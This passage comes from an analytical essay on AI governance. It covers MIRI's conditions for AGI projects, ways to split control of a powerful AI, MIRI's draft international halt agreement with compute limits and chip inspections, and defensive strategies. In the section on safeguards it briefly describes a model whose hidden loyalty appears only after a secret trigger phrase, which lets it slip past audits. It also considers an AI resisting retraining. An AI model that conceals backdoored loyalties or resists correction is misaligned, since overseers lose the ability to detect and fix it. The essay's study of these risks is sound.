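This distrust also helped create more competitors. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI. Anyone proposing a strategy that relies on one trustworthy winner has to explain why people would accept that winner, when even the founders of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, couldn't agree on whom to trust.

### MIRI's conditions for a trustworthy project

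In a 2017 draft, later published as MIRI's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky described the conditions he would want an AGI project to meet. MIRI set these conditions, along with a strong focus on alignment, in its seventh step, and calls a project that meets them operationally adequate. The draft makes several of them more precise. "Trustworthy command" requires that trustworthy people control the project's intellectual property, including any running AGI, both legally and in practice. "Research closure" requires that the project be able to keep its discoveries within a trustworthy group. The project's security must be good enough that foreign spies can't steal the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year. Its leaders and staff must be credibly committed to the welfare of people alive now as well as to a good long-term future.

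In December 2017, MIRI wrote that it knew of no project that met all its conditions, but that it could see various ways for projects to meet them.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company but not practical control. In November 2023, it dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had practical control because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. If AI systems did their work, a threat to leave would have little effect, and practical control would pass to whoever could give the systems orders.

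MIRI's conditions would make a project safer, but they don't give outsiders much protection against it. Research closure and strong security keep out thieves, but also journalists, foreign governments and anyone else who might check whether the command was still trustworthy. The conditions also cover a project only before and during its work, so a leader who met them all on the day the project succeeded could change his mind a year later, or die and leave the AI to someone worse.

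### If a state or coalition holds the advantage

A democratic state has courts, elections and a free press to restrain its leaders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes ways to add to these restraints if the US government takes over AGI development. It takes no position on whether the government should do so. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what the AI may do. Both the leadership and the technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. The project would also prepare for internal power grabs, and staff could raise concerns anonymously through a representative.

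Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders to plan from the start how they would use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away rivals' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and accepts that it may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy. These conditions are particularly hard to meet while also ending the acute risk period, because a rival that is free to run its own AI programme could build an unaligned superintelligence, but forcing it to admit American inspectors to every data centre would take away some of its sovereignty.

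These restraints may hold while the danger lasts, because the project still needs Congress for money and its staff for expertise. It is much less clear what would bind the state once it has won. The government would decide when the danger had passed, and it would have a reason to say it hadn't. Egypt's government kept renewing a state of emergency from 1981 until 2012, citing terrorism and drug trafficking.

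Leaders also change. Suppose, for illustration, that each president has a 95% chance of using the advantage only to block dangerous AI. The chance that ten presidents in a row do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A single failure could be permanent, because a president whose police and army consisted of loyal AI systems might never have to face another election.

A coalition of states has some protection that a single state lacks, because its members can watch and resist one another. But this works only while each member has something the others need. If all the data centres were in the United States, the other members could object to what the Americans did but might be unable to stop it. Giving every member its own copy of the AI would solve that problem, but thieves would have more places to steal it from and more leaders could misuse it. A coalition could also be fair to its own members while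 treating everyone outside it as subjects.

### Whether safeguards would last

The most familiar safeguard is to split control of the AI among several people. Suppose a company has five directors, and each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to help seize power. If one of them controlled the AI alone, the risk would be 10%. If any new use of the AI required three of the five to agree, the risk would be less than 1%. But if the chief executive had chosen the other four for their loyalty to him, it would be close to 10% again. Stopping the AI should also be easier than starting it, for instance by letting any one director shut it down.

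Split control prevents a decisive strategic advantage from belonging to any one person. It can last after the advantage is won as long as no one can use the advantage without the others. It fails if one of them can have the AI bypass the access controls, or if one of them keeps the computers in his own building and employs the guards. The directors would have to set it up before the AI became powerful, while everyone still had something to bargain with.

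A second safeguard is to give the AI public instructions and have outsiders check that it follows them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, tells them to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and to audit their models for secret loyalties.

Such audits could catch a careless plotter, but a careful one might make the loyalty appear only after the model is given a secret phrase. If the phrase were a string of eight letters, an auditor who tried a thousand strings a second would need more than six years to try all of the roughly 209 billion possibilities. Auditors could do better by examining the training data and the model's internal workings, if the company let them and nobody had tampered with the records.

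The audit also covers only the model as it exists that day. A holder whom nobody could compel might dismiss the auditors and retrain the AI. An AI that resisted this retraining would be the only safeguard left once every human institution had lost its power. But it would also resist correction if its instructions contained a mistake, which is the behaviour that worries alignment researchers.

The holder could also promise in advance to share the benefits, and keeping that promise could cost it relatively little. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, the holder could give away 10% of the total, and everyone else would have ten times as much as the whole world produces now. Even a fairly selfish holder might do that. But the recipients would have no power to respond if the payments stopped, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

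OpenAI's history shows how such promises can weaken long before anyone has a decisive advantage. From 2019 it capped its investors' profits, and anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. In a 2022 message that OpenAI has published, the sender saw the cap as the only way to raise enough capital and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity". OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. The nonprofit still controls the company and holds a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026, but the stake is an ordinary shareholding, so the nonprofit is no longer entitled to everything above a cap.

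Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused its leaders in court of turning it into a for-profit business behind his back. In May 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case had raised the question of whether the founders' messages created a formal charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and the dismissal left it unanswered. If one of the richest people in the world can't get an answer from a working court, most people could expect little from suing a company that had more power than the court.

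### Lock-in of values

Lock-in occurs when one set of values or rules becomes permanent, or nearly so. Absolute power does not always lead to it. The general Sulla seized Rome with his army and became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit. He had many opponents killed, rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate, and then resigned, although nobody could have forced him to. Within about ten years, other politicians had undone much of his work.

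Sulla's resignation is some evidence that a holder may give up power voluntarily, though Julius Caesar later became dictator for life and kept the office until his assassination. Sulla's failure to make his constitution last may matter more. He grew old and died, and the people who enforced his rules could change their minds. AI systems trained to enforce a ruler's wishes would not age, and they could train their replacements to enforce the same wishes.

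Lock-in can be dangerous even when the person imposing it has good intentions. A kind, well-educated European ruler in 1700 might have permanently fixed laws that allowed slavery and barred women from public life. People today presumably have moral blind spots too, which is one reason MIRI wants the big decisions to wait for the stable period.

A safeguard against a bad holder has to be a rule that the holder can't change, but making rules permanent is a form of lock-in. Fixing only a few rules would do less damage. For example, the AI might permanently refuse to help anyone cancel an election or build an unaligned superintelligence, but leave taxes, borders and everything else to elected governments. Someone would still have to get those few rules right before the AI became too powerful to correct.

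## Ending the period without one dominant power

If humanity could end the acute risk period without a single winner, nobody would have to trust one. Governments could jointly stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Or many companies and states could use AI they can control to protect the world from uncontrolled AI. Either would be a pivotal process in Critch's sense, since many institutions would have to bring it about over time.

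### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work on governance at MIRI, which already favoured a halt when they made the comparison. They rate each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
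| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the light-touch scenario, governments mostly leave AI companies alone. The national project is the strategy of winning the race, in which the US government rushes to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. The threat of sabotage scenario is much the same as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In the remaining scenario, governments first build the legal and technical "off switch" that MIRI wants, and later use it to impose a halt.

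The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments and depend on MIRI's view that alignment is very hard. Someone who thought a careful national project would probably align its AI would give that project a lower rating for loss of control, and the halt would lose much of its advantage. Barnett and Scher also admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, because people would still have to solve alignment, perhaps over decades.

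The off switch is easier to justify than the halt. A government that doubts AI will kill everyone could still want the ability to stop it, just as a factory owner who expects no accidents installs an emergency stop button.

### The terms of MIRI's draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues first published in November 2025 would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller projects would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

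DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward. At the declared sites, they would use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work to check that it was what the owner claimed. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let people run an existing model but make it impractical to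 train a large new one.

Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 hidden H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A government that hid 1,600 and could connect them efficiently would need about a week to reach 10^24 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^26. A secret attempt to go far beyond the limit would therefore probably require a site large enough to find.

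That margin would shrink if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and someone with 16 H100s could train it in a week. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or greatly reduces the computation needed to train it, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific uses such as drug discovery.

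The research ban is the hardest part to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But they admit that a secret project to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

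An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would make all decisions by consensus, including whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. The two powers would have to rely on their own spies and on whistleblowers, whom the draft would protect and offer asylum. If one country refused an inspection, that would be a warning sign, but the other would still have to decide how to respond.

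The draft may also be too old to fit the AI of late 2026. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors would mainly have to look for new training. Now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, a country could use its permitted models to do banned research. Inspectors would have to know what people were asking those models to do, which is more intrusive and harder to check. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would happen if governments waited.

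### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others continued, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft agreement therefore has to deal with countries that stay out.

Members would not normally sell those countries AI chips or the machines for making them, though they could let them rent computing power at monitored sites. If credible evidence showed that a country was trying to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it end the attack, and could not annex territory or use the attack to change the country's government. Other members would promise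 not to retaliate.

The country under attack would not have made that promise. If Russia stayed out, it could respond to a strike on a data centre with a nuclear threat, as any nuclear power could today. The threat of force would therefore work best against weaker states. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join once the United States and China have, partly because membership would give them security and access to chips.

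MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance against a common enemy. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The paper uses the comparison to explain why rivals might cooperate at great expense and why deterrence would not be enough. Some leaders and companies may want the rewards of superintelligence so much that no threat of punishment would stop them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build it. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

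These alliances faced enemies that everyone could see, such as the Persian army in Greece. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and many informed people doubt that it would be hostile. Members of an alliance to halt its development would also have to restrain their own companies, which is harder than agreeing to fight someone else. The Chinese alliance is not an encouraging precedent for a halt that might last decades, because the two sides distrusted each other throughout and were fighting a full civil war again within a year of Japan's surrender.

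### Whether the great powers would want a halt

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives an example in which two countries could agree to slow down without either making a sacrifice. A country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence in a hurry, 60% if its rival does so first, and 10% if neither hurries. A country that expects its rival to race should race too, since this lowers the risk and may put it in charge if humanity survives. But if it expects its rival to hold back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is essentially the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

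The example works only if both governments believe numbers like these. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but expresses his own views here, points out that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would race no matter what the other did.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejected the common view that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. If he is right, inspections that reassure each developer about the others won't be enough, and someone will first have to persuade many developers that slowing down is worthwhile.

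### Defence by many actors

Karnofsky's "deployment problem" is the question of what a developer should do when it is close to building extremely powerful AI. If it hurries, it may cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, someone less careful may build it first. Even if the developer's own AI is safe, others may still be building dangerous systems. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which one mine could kill all the racers.

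He hopes careful developers and governments will together have enough power at every stage to contain the careless ones. They would use each generation of safe AI to prepare for the next. For example, a company could use its AI to look for better alignment methods, protect its model from theft and test whether other models are hiding dangerous abilities. Governments could use AI to look for secret projects. If banks, hospitals and power companies all had good AI defenders, a rogue AI of similar ability would find it harder to steal money or break into their systems.

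Carlsmith calls a similar approach "AI for AI safety". It depends on what he calls a sweet spot, where AI is good enough to speed up this work greatly but still too weak to overpower the people and safeguards that control it. Developers would have to keep AI in this range long enough to finish the work. If AI would normally take two years to pass through the range, a tenfold acceleration would reduce that to about ten weeks.

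This is why Carlsmith also wants to slow AI development. He thinks automated alignment research is extremely important because human researchers are too few and too slow, but even an AI workforce needs time. His *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists practical problems that could make the work fail even if the AIs doing it were trustworthy, such as not having enough data, computers or time. He has no solution beyond doing the work and making time for it.

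Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on automated alignment research. The first AI systems able to do it may not be good enough to solve the problem, and better ones would be more dangerous. They might also be unaligned themselves, and people would then have to force them to do honest work. Their results would also be harder to check than a mathematical proof, because nobody can fully test whether a method will work on superintelligence before superintelligence exists.

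These are good reasons not to count on the approach, but they don't show that it is useless. The work could protect a company's model from theft or reveal that the next system was too dangerous to build, even if it never solved alignment.

### The balance between attack and defence

Defence can end the acute risk period only if defenders keep stopping attacks as dangerous AI spreads. Suppose 1,000 groups each try to cause a catastrophe once a year, and each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about 1%. If cheaper AI lets 100,000 groups try, the same defences leave a yearly risk of about 63%. To bring it back to 1%, the defences would have to cut each attempt's chance of success about a hundredfold.

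AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months in hacking. If a hospital takes a year to repair the flaws that a new closed model can find, attackers could have an open model of similar ability for five to eight months before the repairs are finished. Companies can shorten this period of exposure by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Organizations disclosed a record number of vulnerabilities in June 2026, which suggests that early access helps, although disclosing a flaw doesn't repair every computer that has it.

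Software may be one of the easier things to defend, because a company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because an attacker needs to release a virus only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", the proposal to invest heavily in protective technology, mainly because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Better air filters and stocks of masks would help against many viruses at once, but they would have to be in place before the attack.

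Scher and colleagues go further and think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would lead to at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against in time. Their confidence seems too high, since nobody knows what those technologies would be or what defences a friendly superintelligence might invent. But the approach has to succeed against every catastrophic technology, so even one exception could defeat it.

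### Whether either route needs a collective decisive advantage

If nobody can defend against a technology, people have to prevent its use. Bostrom examined what that might require in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from metal, glass and a source of electricity.

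Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which he does not claim is true, is that if technology keeps advancing, civilization will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, nothing can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that someone would use a technology capable of devastating civilization. One way out would be extremely effective policing combined with effective global government. To show how extreme the policing could be, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around their neck, with cameras and microphones that recorded them all the time.

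Unaligned superintelligence could be what Nick Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If so, preventing it might take so much power that the people who did it would together have a decisive strategic advantage.

There is a good case that both routes would still produce a dominant power. A coalition that enforced a halt would have to find every large cluster of chips and be able to defeat any country that refused to stop. A coalition that could do that could probably dominate every other country, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage under Bostrom's definition, whether or not it wanted to dominate them. The defensive route could have the same result, because Karnofsky's careful actors would monitor dangerous projects around the world, and governments might have to shut some of them down in an emergency.

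Ending the period may not require a dominant power, because watching chips takes much less power than watching people. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and can't dominate anyone. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto the council's decisions, so neither could use the council to rule the other. The coalition also wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage under Pimpale's definition, because its members would have stopped their own development along with everyone else's. If defences were good enough, governments could let people build powerful AI without watching all of them.

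Which case is stronger depends mostly on how much computing hardware it takes to build dangerous AI. As long as it takes thousands of specialized chips, inspectors can leave ordinary people alone, and the coalition's ability to dominate others would come mainly from armies its members already have. If someone could build it on a home computer, inspectors would need something closer to Bostrom's freedom tags. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think doing so would be wrong, which is one reason they want to ban the research that would make such monitoring necessary.

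Carlsmith worries that a world enforcer with a state-like monopoly on force might be undesirable even if it greatly reduced the danger from unaligned AI. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison is fair if someone would soon align superintelligence without the agreement, which MIRI itself thinks very unlikely.

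### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need years of success at solving problems, and there would have to be a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Countries would also need strong protection against misuse and theft. A single project under worldwide supervision could then proceed carefully.

The conditions are sensible but hard to meet. Amodei thinks researchers learn most about the dangers of powerful AI by studying powerful models, and the halt would prevent anyone from building more powerful ones. Researchers could still study the best existing models, which might keep them busy for years, but they would eventually want to test their methods on stronger ones. Carlsmith considers this one of the trickiest problems with slowing AI down, because any rule that lets safety researchers continue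 may also let capabilities advance.

Politics could also make the halt too long or too short. The United States or China could veto ending the halt, perhaps because it had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up. Or a new government could withdraw. If factories had kept producing chips in the meantime, that government could have far more computing power than anyone had when the halt began. The draft would let the council limit chip production for this reason.

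A halt that reliably prevented everyone from building unaligned superintelligence would end the acute risk period, but the period would begin again if the halt collapsed. An imperfect halt would lower the yearly risk but could make the period much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a halt the world would go through five dangerous years with a 4% risk in each, for a total of about 18%. A 30-year halt with a 0.3% yearly risk from cheating would carry a total risk of about 9%. If research during the halt cut the risk in the five dangerous years that followed to 1% a year, the combined total would be about 13%. If the risk in those years stayed at 4%, the combined total would be about 25%, which is worse than with no halt.

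The value of an imperfect halt depends heavily on how people use the time. Soares and Yudkowsky would use it to make people smarter, while Carlsmith would use AI to speed up alignment research for as long as that was safe. Either plan could fail, but both require development to slow down.

### What anyone has agreed to by late 2026

There is public support for some kind of halt. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. The companies and governments that would have to carry out a halt have agreed to much less.

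Amodei's September 2026 essay set out three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, they would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The other two depend on its competitors and governments.

Companies have also paused on their own, but they decide when a pause ends. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, and by early December its GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a delay of at least six weeks, which also ends whenever Anthropic chooses.

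On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on what the companies may build.

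A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These talks don't require either country to limit its AI, but they are closer to what MIRI wants, because Scher and colleagues' staged plan for a full agreement begins with building trust and sharing information.

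None of these steps legally requires a company or government to stop building more powerful AI. Anthropic's share prospectus comes closest to a binding statement, but the law requires Anthropic only to describe its delay truthfully, not to delay.
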